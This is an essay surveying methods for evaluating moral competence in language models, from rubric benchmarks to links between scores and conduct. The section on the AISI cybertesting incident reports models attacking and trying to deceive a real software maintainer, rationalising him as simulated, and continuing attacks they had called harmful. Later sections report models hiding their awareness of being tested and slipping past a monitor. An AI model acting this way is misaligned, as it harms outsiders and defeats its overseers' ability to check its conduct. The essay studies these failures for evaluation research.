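By 2026, language models gave postconventional explanations for most moral dilemmas, so researchers could learn little more by checking whether an explanation sounded mature. Several groups took up the harder question of whether a model gives a good answer because of what matters morally in the case or because it has learned what good answers sound like.

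### Acceptable answers and the reasons behind them

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Julia Haas and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, distinguish moral performance, which means producing morally acceptable answers, from moral competence, the capacity to produce such answers because of the morally relevant considerations. "You can perform well but not understand," co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, told his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026).

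*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) links the terms "competence" and "performance" to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from what the speaker says on a given occasion. A tired person, for example, may make a grammatical slip despite knowing the rule. The worry about language models is the reverse, that their answers suggest more competence than they have.

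The definition of competence includes a cause, so, like Borsboom's definition of validity, it requires more than a set of expected correlations. Haas and colleagues think the cause matters in practice, for instance when a hospital is deciding whether to let a model help allocate organs. Nobody can test every case in advance, and a model that responds to the relevant considerations is more likely to do well in untested cases.

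The main danger is that models can imitate the form of moral reasoning without being capable of it, because their training data includes the standard dilemmas and commentary on them. Haas and colleagues want new questions designed to detect when a model is only producing what people would like to hear. One of their questions involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother, a case that few training texts can have discussed.

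Moral questions also depend on many considerations. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not when the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A tester can write many versions of one scenario, changing a single detail each time. A competent model should change its judgment when the party is added but not when the day changes. Many models would probably change their judgments over irrelevant details. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to alter models' choices.

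Haas and colleagues argue that because cultures differ in their moral views, a benchmark with one answer key may only measure agreement with the people who wrote it. They do not think a cleverer test can resolve these differences, and they suggest an international effort to build tests for particular cultures. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025) found that models agreed with people on real dilemmas where most people gave the same verdict. Where people were divided, the models did not reflect the range of opinion and drew on a narrower set of values. A benchmark that gives credit for the majority verdict would miss this second result.

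Most existing tests fall far short of these demands. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations and found that most use tidy scenarios, score the verdict and assume one right answer.

### Noticing what matters

Moral scenarios are easier for a model when the writer has left out most irrelevant details and used words such as "steal" or "lie" that signal what is morally relevant. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested models without this help. It divided moral competence into five skills: identifying the relevant features of a situation, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall judgment, and recognizing what further information would help.

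In the first experiment, six models and members of the public answered questions about 12 scenarios from published research. About 590 other people then compared the answers in pairs, without a rubric, and chose the better one on each skill. The second experiment used 12 unpublished stories about everyday life. The researchers had removed morally loaded words from these stories and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. This experiment also included answers from professional moral philosophers.

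On the published scenarios, four of the six models did better than the public at identifying relevant features, and no model did significantly worse on any skill. On the new stories, no model did better than the public at identifying relevant features, and three did worse. The differences were modest. Converting the published estimates to win rates suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers would have won about 54 percent of comparisons with the public's on the published scenarios and 41 percent on the new stories. Models and people did about equally well on the new stories at explaining why features matter and reaching a judgment.

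This is good evidence that standard scenarios overstate some models' moral competence, but weaker evidence that irrelevant details caused the difference, because the new stories were also absent from the training data and most of the people comparing the answers lived in Britain instead of North America. Testing the same models on the new stories with and without the irrelevant details would isolate the effect of those details.

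General reading skill could also explain the result, since many reading tests require finding the important facts in a cluttered text. A simple control would be to ask the models which facts in the same stories matter legally or medically. A model that also misses those has a reading problem rather than a moral one. Kilov and colleagues did not run this control. They acknowledge that style may have swayed the people comparing the answers, and that their design could not show how the five skills relate to one another.

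The researchers had predicted that philosophers would outscore the public, but the philosophers did not do so on any skill. Perhaps training in moral argument does not help people notice things. Outscoring the public was also difficult because the researchers used the best of several answers from each group. The people comparing answers may also have failed to recognize better ones. On average, 73 percent of them sided with the majority, compared with about 64 percent if eight people chose at random.

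*Crocodile Tears*, by Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, has something closer to a non-moral control. It gave four models a test of moral sensitivity that psychologists had used with people. In a "taboo" trade-off, a moral value such as worker safety competes with an ordinary one such as profit. In a "tragic" trade-off, two moral values compete. In a "routine" trade-off, neither option has moral weight. People find tragic choices the hardest.

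The models chose the moral value in every taboo trade-off and rated these choices as easy, with an average difficulty of 2.3 against 4.7 for tragic ones. They rated routine choices at 4.9, however, so their ratings could reflect how evenly matched the options were, regardless of the moral stakes. Without the routine choices, the ratings would have looked like evidence of moral sensitivity. GPT-4o showed the human pattern in 13 of 15 runs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in only one.

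### Scoring an argument against a rubric

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides written standards for good moral reasoning, whereas asking people which answer is better leaves their standards unstated and does not scale. It contains 1,000 dilemmas with more than one defensible answer. In some, a person wants advice, for example about whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend made to show they care. In others, an AI agent must decide what to do, for example whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about these cases, at least 20 for each.

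The scoring works as follows:

1. The model reasons about a dilemma. The main analysis uses its thinking trace, the text it produces before its final answer. For closed models, this is usually only a summary.
2. A judge model decides whether the text meets each criterion.
3. Each criterion has a weight, from 3 for something critically important to −3 for something critically detrimental.
4. The score is, in effect, the share of the total weight that the model handled correctly, so a perfect answer earns 100.

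Suppose a case has four criteria weighted 3, 2, 2 and −3, so that their absolute values total 10. A model that meets the first two, misses the third and avoids the harmful one earns 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 of 10 points, or 80 percent.

Chiu and colleagues chose a cheap judge model that scored about 76 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with human experts, only a point below the best model they tried. More importantly, the rubrics do not simply reward one verdict. When experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in the same 30 cases, the two sets earned nearly equal scores. The rubrics were less effective at separating very good reasoning from middling reasoning, according to *Notes on MoReBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

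Chiu and colleagues also report that neither a model's size nor its scores in mathematics, coding and science predict its MoReBench score. Scale AI, one of the organizations behind the benchmark, calls moral reasoning "a distinct and underdeveloped capability" on its *MoReBench* page. If so, MoReBench measures something separate from general capability, unlike ETHICS, whose scores closely followed it.

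A low correlation has other possible explanations, though. Later scores for 13 models, most of them large and recent, ranged only from 63 to 75, which is narrow enough to weaken any correlation. Mathematics and coding tests are also a fairly undemanding comparison. A test of reading comprehension or essay writing would have been a harder one, because a model that writes full, explicit explanations will meet more criteria. *Notes on MoReBench* makes a similar point about larger models, which may do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

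The harder version of the benchmark corrects very severely for length. It multiplies the score by 1,000 and divides it by the average number of characters in a response. A model that scores 70 with 4,000 characters ends up with 17.5, while one that scores 50 with 2,000 gets 25. When models have similar raw scores but very different response lengths, the ranking mostly reflects which model wrote less. It would then correlate poorly with mathematics scores for reasons unrelated to morality.

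Convergent evidence is also limited. *Notes on MoReBench* reports that scores for thinking traces and final answers were moderately correlated only in the length-corrected version. That version divides both scores by length, so the correlation could arise solely because some models are wordy in both their traces and their answers.

### The same cases with a different task

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, thought it unfair to compare models with philosophers when the models had to write essays and the philosophers had written rubrics, so they gave models the philosophers' task. (Lazar had also worked on the less favorable study by Kilov and colleagues.) Each model wrote its own rubric for 100 of the cases, and the same judge model checked how much of the human rubric's content the model's rubric contained. The table compares these results with the scores for ordinary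 answers to the same cases.

| Model | Rubric written by the model | Ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

Every model scored 12 to 33 points higher at writing rubrics. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models know most of the considerations philosophers listed and leave some out of their answers for other reasons. This is plausible because a good answer follows a line of argument and does not mention everything that might be relevant.

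Scoring against a list of criteria rewards completeness and reveals little about judgment. GPT-5.4's rubrics averaged about 36 criteria per case, compared with 23 in the philosophers' rubrics, so they had more chances to match. The results for small models also suggest that the task is easy. Mistral 7B, an old model small enough to run on a good home computer, outscored Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either both models have nearly all the moral knowledge the rubrics require, or the task cannot measure the difference between them. Ordinary answers did separate the large models from the small ones, which weakens the claim that MoReBench scores are largely unrelated to general capability.

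Across the seven models, the two sets of scores correlate at about 0.44. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this compares one trait measured by two methods, and the agreement is weak. With so few models, however, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9.

Zhu and Lazar then compared the content of the rubrics. Even in 100 cases chosen to favor the philosophers, they counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in a philosopher's, summed across comparisons with 11 models. In a case about a journalist asked to write an admiring piece on a band whose singer faces credible allegations, the philosopher's rubric included the possibility that the other members were blameless, while GPT-5.4's included the possibility that the journalist, a lifelong fan, was biased. Both are good points, but nearly half of what the models added concerned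 practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, and Zhu and Lazar concede that some of it may not count as a moral consideration.

Last, they argue that many of the human-written criteria were too narrow. MoReBench's instructions required each criterion to describe something most good answers would include. One criterion, for a case in which a patient doubts a therapist's advice to take medication, required answers to mention the bad precedent of ignoring a therapist. A thoughtful answer could easily omit this. GPT-5.4 flagged 44 percent of the criteria as too narrow and proposed broader versions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. With the new wording, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

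A broader criterion is easier to meet, so a rise was almost certain. Language models also decided which criteria to broaden. Two other judge models agreed that the philosophers' rubrics were less general than the models' rubrics, so the finding does not depend on GPT-5.4, but all three judges may prefer the way models write. A panel of philosophers who did not know the source of each criterion could check for this preference.

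Rewriting the rubrics made the exam easier for all the models but left their ranking almost intact, since their scores before and after correlate at about 0.96. Asking for rubrics instead of answers may have reordered the models, as method variance does. Neither version can establish whether models are good or bad at moral reasoning in absolute terms, because a change of wording alone moved the average by 18 points, while only 12 points separated the best of the 13 models from the worst. To interpret the absolute scores, researchers would need many people to answer the same dilemmas and the same judge to score their answers. Zhu and Lazar point out that without such a comparison, nobody can say whether 60 percent is a good score.

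They also limit their conclusion to structured dilemmas, in which someone has already selected the facts, so it does not contradict the finding that models miss relevant details in cluttered stories. It also does not show that moral considerations produced the answers.

### Ranking moral wrongs

Another approach avoids rubrics and expert answers by testing whether a model's choices are consistent with one another. Suppose a model judges that injuring a stranger is worse than betraying a friend, betraying a friend is worse than desecrating a temple, and desecrating a temple is worse than injuring a stranger. No ranking of the three wrongs could produce these answers, because a ranking must be transitive: if the first wrong is worse than the second and the second is worse than the third, the first must be worse than the third.

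*Do large language models rank moral values?* describes a test of this condition on five models in 2026. The researchers wrote choices between violations of seven moral principles, including physical care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. Seven principles make 21 pairs. They used six sets of examples, from severe to mild, and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They did not ask for explanations. They read off the probability that the model assigned to each option as its first word, and applied three standards:

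- **A weak ranking:** one order of the principles agrees with the model's more probable choice in every pair. Of the 60 sets, 36 passed.
- **A firm ranking:** the model also gives each of those choices a probability of at least 90 percent. Only 8 sets passed, 6 of them from GPT-5.2.
- **A mixture of rankings:** the probabilities could come from switching among several consistent orders, as a person with mixed feelings might. Here 13 sets passed.

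A model choosing at random would produce a consistent ranking of seven principles in only about one of every 416 sets, so the first result shows that the choices had a good deal of structure. But much of that structure was unstable. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, physical harm fell from the worst wrong to the second least serious.

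Averaging the answers over all the sets hid this. Four of the five models then seemed to share a sensible hierarchy, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. An invented example with three wrongs, A, B and C, shows how this can happen:

| Probability of judging | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
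|---|---|---|---|
| A worse than B | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| B worse than C | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| A worse than C | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

In each set, the more probable choices form a cycle, but the averages give the order A, B, C. So averaging, the usual remedy for unstable answers, can make the model appear to have values that its choices did not reflect in any single set.

As the researchers say, transitivity is necessary for this kind of moral weighing but not sufficient. A model could pass by ranking the sentences according to how violent their words are. The averaged hierarchy may reflect severity more than principle, because in every set people had rated the examples of physical harm as more severe than those of disloyalty. Conversely, a model could fail because it is inconsistent in general, not just about morality. All 60 sets concerned moral wrongs, so the study cannot show whether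 the same models would be more reliable on a nonmoral task, such as ranking animals by weight. The researchers also had to switch off extended reasoning to obtain the probabilities, and models may do better when they reason first.

### Structural conditions for agents

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, applied a similar idea to models acting as agents. They argue that researchers should ask whether an agent's decisions reflect any coherent policy before asking whether it has the right values. Each of their three scripted scenarios ends in one decision: whether to enter an intervention code without a manager's approval during a chemical leak, whether to sell a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer, and whether to tell a prospective bank customer about data policies instead of sending a link.

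For each scenario, they wrote five paraphrases and five levels of stakes, and ran every combination 100 times. They also wrote versions in which everyone concerned agreed on what the agent should do. From the share of runs in which the agent took the action, they calculated four scores:

- **Stability** is 1 if the rate is the same for every paraphrase, and 0 if the agent always acts on some paraphrases and never on others, in as even a split as possible.
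- **Monotonicity** is the net change in the rate as the stakes rise, divided by the total movement up and down. If the rate goes from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the net change is 0.8 and the total is 1.6, so the score is 0.5 before a correction for chance.
- **Decisiveness** is 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), averaged over the levels, where *p* is the rate. An agent that acts half the time scores 0, and one that acts 90 percent of the time scores 0.64.
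- **Pareto viability** is 2*c* − 1, where *c* is how often the agent makes the agreed choice when there is no longer a conflict.

The overall score multiplies the four and takes the fourth root, so a zero on any of them gives zero overall.

None of the nine models did well throughout. Average scores over the three scenarios ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. Paraphrasing one scenario changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted by 99 percentage points at a single level of stakes. A model's score does not depend on which side of a dilemma it takes. In the bank scenario, Claude nearly always disclosed the information and Kimi usually withheld it, yet they scored 0.81 and 0.80. Claude lost points because it kept disclosing after the legal team said the internal documents contained errors.

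A simple program that always entered the code during the leak, unless the text said intervention was unnecessary, could outperform all of the models. It would score close to 1 in that scenario without weighing any moral considerations. Libert and colleagues present the conditions as a minimum and warn that training models to meet them could encourage rigid rule-following. A high score therefore rules out only one kind of incompetence. A low score is also ambiguous, because Libert and colleagues note that changes in wording disrupt models' performance on ordinary capability tests too, and they included no non-moral decision for comparison.

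Their published scores allow a partial check on whether the scenarios measure one general trait. If they do, a model that scores well in one scenario should tend to score well in the others, whether that trait is moral competence or just consistency. Across the nine models, scores for the leak correlate at about −0.58 with scores for the bank and at 0.38 with scores for the sale, while scores for the bank and the sale correlate at −0.34. With so few models, each correlation is compatible with zero, but together they give no sign of a common trait. Libert and colleagues therefore advise against using the averages to rank models. A bank could still learn something useful from the scenario about data policies if it tested its own agent with its own instructions and many different wordings.

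## Whether scores predict moral conduct

When a bank tests its own agent in a realistic scenario, it learns something about how the agent may act at work, but most moral benchmarks cover only what a model judges, recommends or explains. Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts something outside the test that it ought to predict, which psychologists call the criterion. Employers used job performance as the criterion for emotional intelligence. For moral reasoning, the obvious criterion is conduct. If a test has criterion validity, people with high scores should cheat less or help more than people with low scores. To check this, researchers must also measure conduct, which is difficult.

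### Honesty in different situations

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal with no apparent risk of being caught. In one test, pupils marked their own papers with an answer key, and the researchers compared the papers with a secret record of the original answers. In another, children had to write inside small circles with their eyes shut, and a score too high to be luck meant they had peeked.

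Hartshorne and May found that a child who copied from an answer key once was likely to do so again on a similar test. But behavior in one kind of situation poorly predicted behavior in another, and different tests of honesty correlated at only about 0.23 on average. Children's knowledge of moral rules was also only weakly related to what they did. The researchers concluded that honesty is mostly a collection of habits tied to particular situations.

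Later psychologists thought this went too far. A single act is an unreliable measure of general honesty, much as a single word is an unreliable test of vocabulary. By the usual formula for combining measures, the total of ten honesty tests that correlate with one another at 0.23 would have a reliability of (10 × 0.23) / (1 + 9 × 0.23), or about 0.75. Rushton, Brainerd and Pressley made this argument in 1983 from Hartshorne and May's results on altruism. Any two altruism tests correlated at about 0.20, but children's total scores on five tests correlated at 0.61 with their reputations among teachers and classmates.

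The low correlations also limit how well any test of moral reasoning could predict a single act. Even a perfect measure of general honesty would correlate with one act at only about 0.48, the square root of 0.23. A correlation of 0.20 between a moral reasoning test and cheating in one experiment is therefore less weak than it looks, but it gives little basis for predicting whether the same people would steal.

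### Moral reasoning and behavior

In 1980, Augusto Blasi reviewed about 75 studies of moral reasoning and action, and roughly three-quarters reported a relationship between the two. The strongest evidence was that delinquents reason differently about moral questions from other young people. It was less clear that people at higher stages were more honest or altruistic. The studies gave little support to the idea that postconventional thinkers are better than others at resisting social pressure when they act, which is a problem for a theory that defines them by their willingness to judge social norms. Blasi later proposed that people act on their moral judgments when being moral is central to their sense of self, and a test of reasoning does not measure how central it is.

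Rest and colleagues cite a review in which Defining Issues Test (DIT) scores had statistically significant links to 32 of 47 measures of helpful behavior and professional decisions. Chance alone would produce only two or three significant results. Selective publication may have inflated the count but is unlikely to explain all of it.

However, a count of significant results does not show how strongly DIT scores predict behavior, because significance also depends on the number of participants. If all 47 results had come from samples of 50 people, a true correlation of about 0.34 would typically make 32 of them significant, and DIT scores would explain 12 percent of the variation in behavior. With samples of 1,000, a true correlation of about 0.08 would typically produce the same count, but the scores would explain less than 1 percent of the variation.

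Stams and colleagues combined 50 studies in 2006 and found that young offenders scored about 0.76 standard deviations lower on moral judgment than others their age. They concluded that this substantial difference remained after controlling for intelligence and social background. But young offenders are an extreme group, and a test that separates them from other teenagers may be much worse at predicting which of two ordinary office workers will inflate an expense claim.

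Researchers have to control for verbal ability here too, because it may be related to conduct as well as to DIT scores. Hartshorne and May found that more intelligent children cheated less, perhaps partly because a child who knows the answers has less reason to copy them. Suppose DIT scores correlate at 0.30 with honest behavior, and verbal ability correlates at 0.50 with DIT scores and at 0.40 with honest behavior. Verbal ability then accounts for 0.20 of the 0.30 (0.50 times 0.40), and controlling for it reduces the correlation between DIT scores and honesty to about 0.13. The count of 32 does not show how much of the DIT's link with behavior would remain after controlling for verbal ability.

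### A model's answers and its actions

Researchers can ask a language model about an act and then test whether it performs the act, repeating this hundreds of times from the same starting point, which is impossible with a child. Benchmarks usually measure only judgments, as ETHICS does, or only actions, as MACHIAVELLI does. Kasat and colleagues found a mismatch between models' justifications and their choices, but the models only said what they would do, so the mismatch was between two kinds of answer.

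The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured both scores and conduct after an incident in one of its own tests. In July 2026, it was testing how well models could retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the models had access to the open internet and some of their safety filters were off. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model tried to deceive a maintainer of public software who had no part in the test. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to AISI (2026).

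Mythos 5 had called the maintainer a "persona", as if the person were a character in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped it:

1. They took the summary of its progress that Mythos 5 would have used to continue the task, and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones.
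2. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the model was on the real internet.
3. They let a model continue the task from this summary for up to 50 turns, with a simulator standing in for the internet.
4. Separately, they gave a model the same summary and asked whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules of the exercise.

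The researchers ran the third step 25 times per model at each of nine levels of information. With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The model therefore responded far more to a prohibition than to the facts that made its conduct wrong. Mythos 5 would have done fairly well on separate tests of whether it obeys clear rules and whether it recognizes harm, but neither test would have shown that, without a rule, recognizing the harm made no difference to what it did.

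Six other models consistently answered that the attack would cause harm. Five of them frequently continued it anyway, and only Claude Opus 5.5 never did. If the question had been a benchmark item, all six would have earned full marks, so their scores could not have predicted which one would not continue.

The size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their behavior. The other models that attacked tended to do so when they said the maintainer was not real. Some of their inconsistency may therefore be between judging that the attack would hurt a real person and judging that the maintainer was not real.

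Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training a model to behave well carries over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they had no access to the details of the training. Their transcripts suggest a simpler partial explanation, which is that models often don't notice the moral issue. Among the runs in which a model continued the attack, the share in which it considered harm to real people at all ranged from 11 to 57 percent, depending on the model. A direct question raises the moral issue for the model, as a tidy moral dilemma does, but in a long technical task the model has to notice it unprompted.

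When asked about the maintainer, Mythos 5 often argued on poor grounds that the person was simulated. For example, it cited the maintainer's use of AI coding tools, which is common among real programmers. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that would let the model carry on, and they call this "motivated reasoning". Less capable Claude models used such arguments less often, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

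It is hard to know whether such arguments caused the conduct or only accompanied it. Rest and colleagues raised the same problem about people when they argued for their questionnaire over interviews. They noted that Kohlberg's interviewees talked like John Rawls and Carol Gilligan's talked like feminists, and suspected that when people explain their moral judgments, they repeat theories they have picked up. Järviniemi and colleagues rely heavily on models' written reasoning and acknowledge that they cannot verify it.

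To see how common the behavior was, they also ran eight models through 100 other simulated cybersecurity scenarios. The table shows how often each model attempted the final step of an attack on an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

| Model | Attempted the final step | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
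| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 stopped mostly because it predicted that the attack would fail. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone ahead. A good conduct score can therefore reflect a lack of skill, as can a good score on a sycophancy test.

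The models' conduct also varied with the situation, as children's did in Hartshorne and May's studies. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 frequently continued the attack in the replay of the incident but almost never attempted the final step in the new scenarios. The two measures differ in that the replay began with an attack already under way and counted preparations as continuing it. Even so, anyone who used one test to predict the results of the other would have badly misjudged both models.

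### Awareness of being tested

Hartshorne and May's method depended on the children not knowing that anyone was testing their honesty. People who know they are being tested can try to look better than they are, and they often succeed on personality questionnaires. The counterpart in language models is evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize a test.

Only 2 percent of Mythos 5's runs on the 100 scenarios included written reasoning that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. The share was much higher for more recent Claude models, which also behaved better.

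Models may recognize tests more often than they say so in their output. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 directly what the exercise was for, 45 percent of its answers identified it as at least partly an alignment test. In AISI tests described in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72 percent of the time and disclosed this in 11 percent of interactions. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) applied linear probes, simple classifiers that work from a model's internal activity, to Llama 3.3 70B. The probes could distinguish test prompts from the kind real users write, and they correctly classified existing safety tests as tests.

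An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model acts harmfully 1 percent of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 20 percent of the time when it does not. If it suspects a test in 95 percent of evaluation runs, it will act harmfully in about 2 percent of them. If it suspects a test in 5 percent of its real work, it will act harmfully in about 19 percent of that work, nearly ten times the rate in the evaluation. Adding more scenarios to the evaluation would make the 2 percent estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the rate in real work.

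A model's awareness that it is being tested is harmless if it doesn't change the model's behavior, so researchers need to measure its effect as well as how often it occurs. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes Anthropic for reporting mostly how often it occurs. In Anthropic's audits, which used tools for reading a model's internal states, awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

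A test could make a model look worse than it is if the model treats its targets as imaginary and does things it would not do to real people, or better than it is if the model detects a moral test and restrains itself. In 89 percent of the simulated runs, GPT-6 Astra's output included a statement that its tools were returning invented results, and Järviniemi and colleagues therefore excluded it from their main comparison of answers and actions. They also warn that the better conduct of the newer Claude models could reflect greater awareness of the test rather than better values.

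### Evidence from real use

Tests of agents are artificial, as question-and-answer benchmarks are. AISI switched off safeguards, set a task whose goal was to break into computers, and gave the models accounts of earlier failed attempts. A model that goes too far under these conditions may still behave well in ordinary work, such as assisting an accountant. Järviniemi and colleagues accept that their results come from cybersecurity challenges and provide no evidence about other situations.

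But the original incident was only partly artificial. The task was an exercise, but the internet and the people on it were real, and Mythos 5's belief that they were simulated did not protect them. The models also gave their direct answers in the same artificial setting as their actions, so artificiality alone can't explain why the two differed. It is still a good reason not to treat the 60 percent in the table as an estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves in ordinary work.

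That estimate would require records of ordinary work, and a count of incidents is hard to interpret without the number of opportunities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which a model might have reached the internet. It found three cases, or one in 47,000. The company later found a fourth, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, a rate of about one in 120 million. Most of the added transcripts probably gave the model no chance to break into anything, so the lower rate is not evidence of better conduct. The transcripts also came from tests, training and other internal work, not from customers.

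Such searches can also miss cases. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by its first filter. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of the company's monitoring systems would probably have overlooked Mythos 5's conduct in one of the four incidents, because the model's bad arguments made its actions look acceptable. A model that is good at justifying itself could therefore score highly on moral reasoning while its misconduct goes undetected.

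A convincing study of criterion validity would record benchmark scores before a group of models went into service. Researchers would then sample real tasks in which each model could do wrong, for instance by misleading a customer to close a sale or hiding a mistake from its user. Reviewers who did not know the scores would judge what the model did, using records of its actions as well as its own account. The sample would have to include several kinds of conduct, because Hartshorne and May found that children who were honest in one situation often cheated in another. The models would also need similar work, because harder jobs give a model more ways to go wrong. If the models with higher moral scores then behaved better than equally capable models with lower ones, a company choosing between them would have a reason to look at the benchmark.

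## Statistical tests of whether a benchmark adds anything

To compare equally capable models, a company needs to measure general capability and hold it constant. Anyone who builds an empathy or ethics benchmark needs to do the same to show that it measures something standard tests miss. Psychologists have long used statistical methods for this, and researchers now apply them to AI benchmarks, though rarely to benchmarks of emotion or morality.

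### The general factor across models

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, tested whether language models show the pattern that led psychologists to propose *g*. They gathered scores on 12 tests for 3,862 models and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Every test correlated positively with every other, at 0.73 on average, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variance, versus 40 to 50 percent in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported a single factor that accounted for 75 percent of the variance on ten benchmarks across 156 models.

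The choice of tests partly explains why test scores correlate more strongly among models than among people. Nine of the 12 tests came from one exam, MMLU, and none required reasoning about shapes or space. Many were very long, which makes scores more reliable and so raises correlations. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than among people.

One of the tests, labeled "ethics", combined exam questions on international law, business ethics and philosophy. Its scores correlated at 0.98 with a test of health knowledge and at 0.99 with a test of miscellaneous knowledge that included marketing and computer security. Any of the three would have ranked the models almost identically. The questions tested knowledge, so a benchmark of moral judgment might behave differently, but its builder would have to show that.

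Ilić and Gignac also found that the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns argues that the factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size. Across 4,395 models, Kearns found an average correlation of 0.64 between scores on 19 reasoning and language tasks. When Kearns predicted each task's scores from the number of parameters and subtracted the predictions, the average correlation between the remainders fell to 0.48.

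Size therefore explains some of the overlap, but most of the overlap remained after accounting for it. If size were all that the tasks had in common, it would have to explain roughly 64 percent of the variation in a typical task, but it explained at most 52 percent in any of the 19. The number of parameters is also a crude measure of scale, because it leaves out the amount and quality of the text a model learned from.

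Kearns also argues from a comparison of two factor analyses. A standard one found a dominant factor with 72 percent of the shared variance. The other found several smaller factors, but it both accounted for size and rescaled the scores so that gains near the top and bottom of the range counted for more. When Kearns rescaled the scores without accounting for size, the dominant factor split in almost the same way, so the rescaling probably caused the change. The general factor may well reflect more than size, but an empathy benchmark that only repeats it adds nothing either way.

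### Removing capability from a correlation

A benchmark builder can do with general capability what Kearns did with size. A partial correlation is the correlation between two scores after removing what each shares with a third score.

Suppose two empathy benchmarks correlate at 0.80 with each other, and at 0.90 and 0.85 with general capability. The 0.80 looks like good convergent evidence. But if the two benchmarks had nothing in common except capability, they would still correlate at 0.90 × 0.85, or 0.765. The partial correlation takes the small difference between 0.80 and 0.765 and scales it by the variation that capability leaves unexplained in each benchmark:

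(0.80 − 0.90 × 0.85) / √((1 − 0.90²) × (1 − 0.85²)) = 0.035 / 0.230 ≈ 0.15

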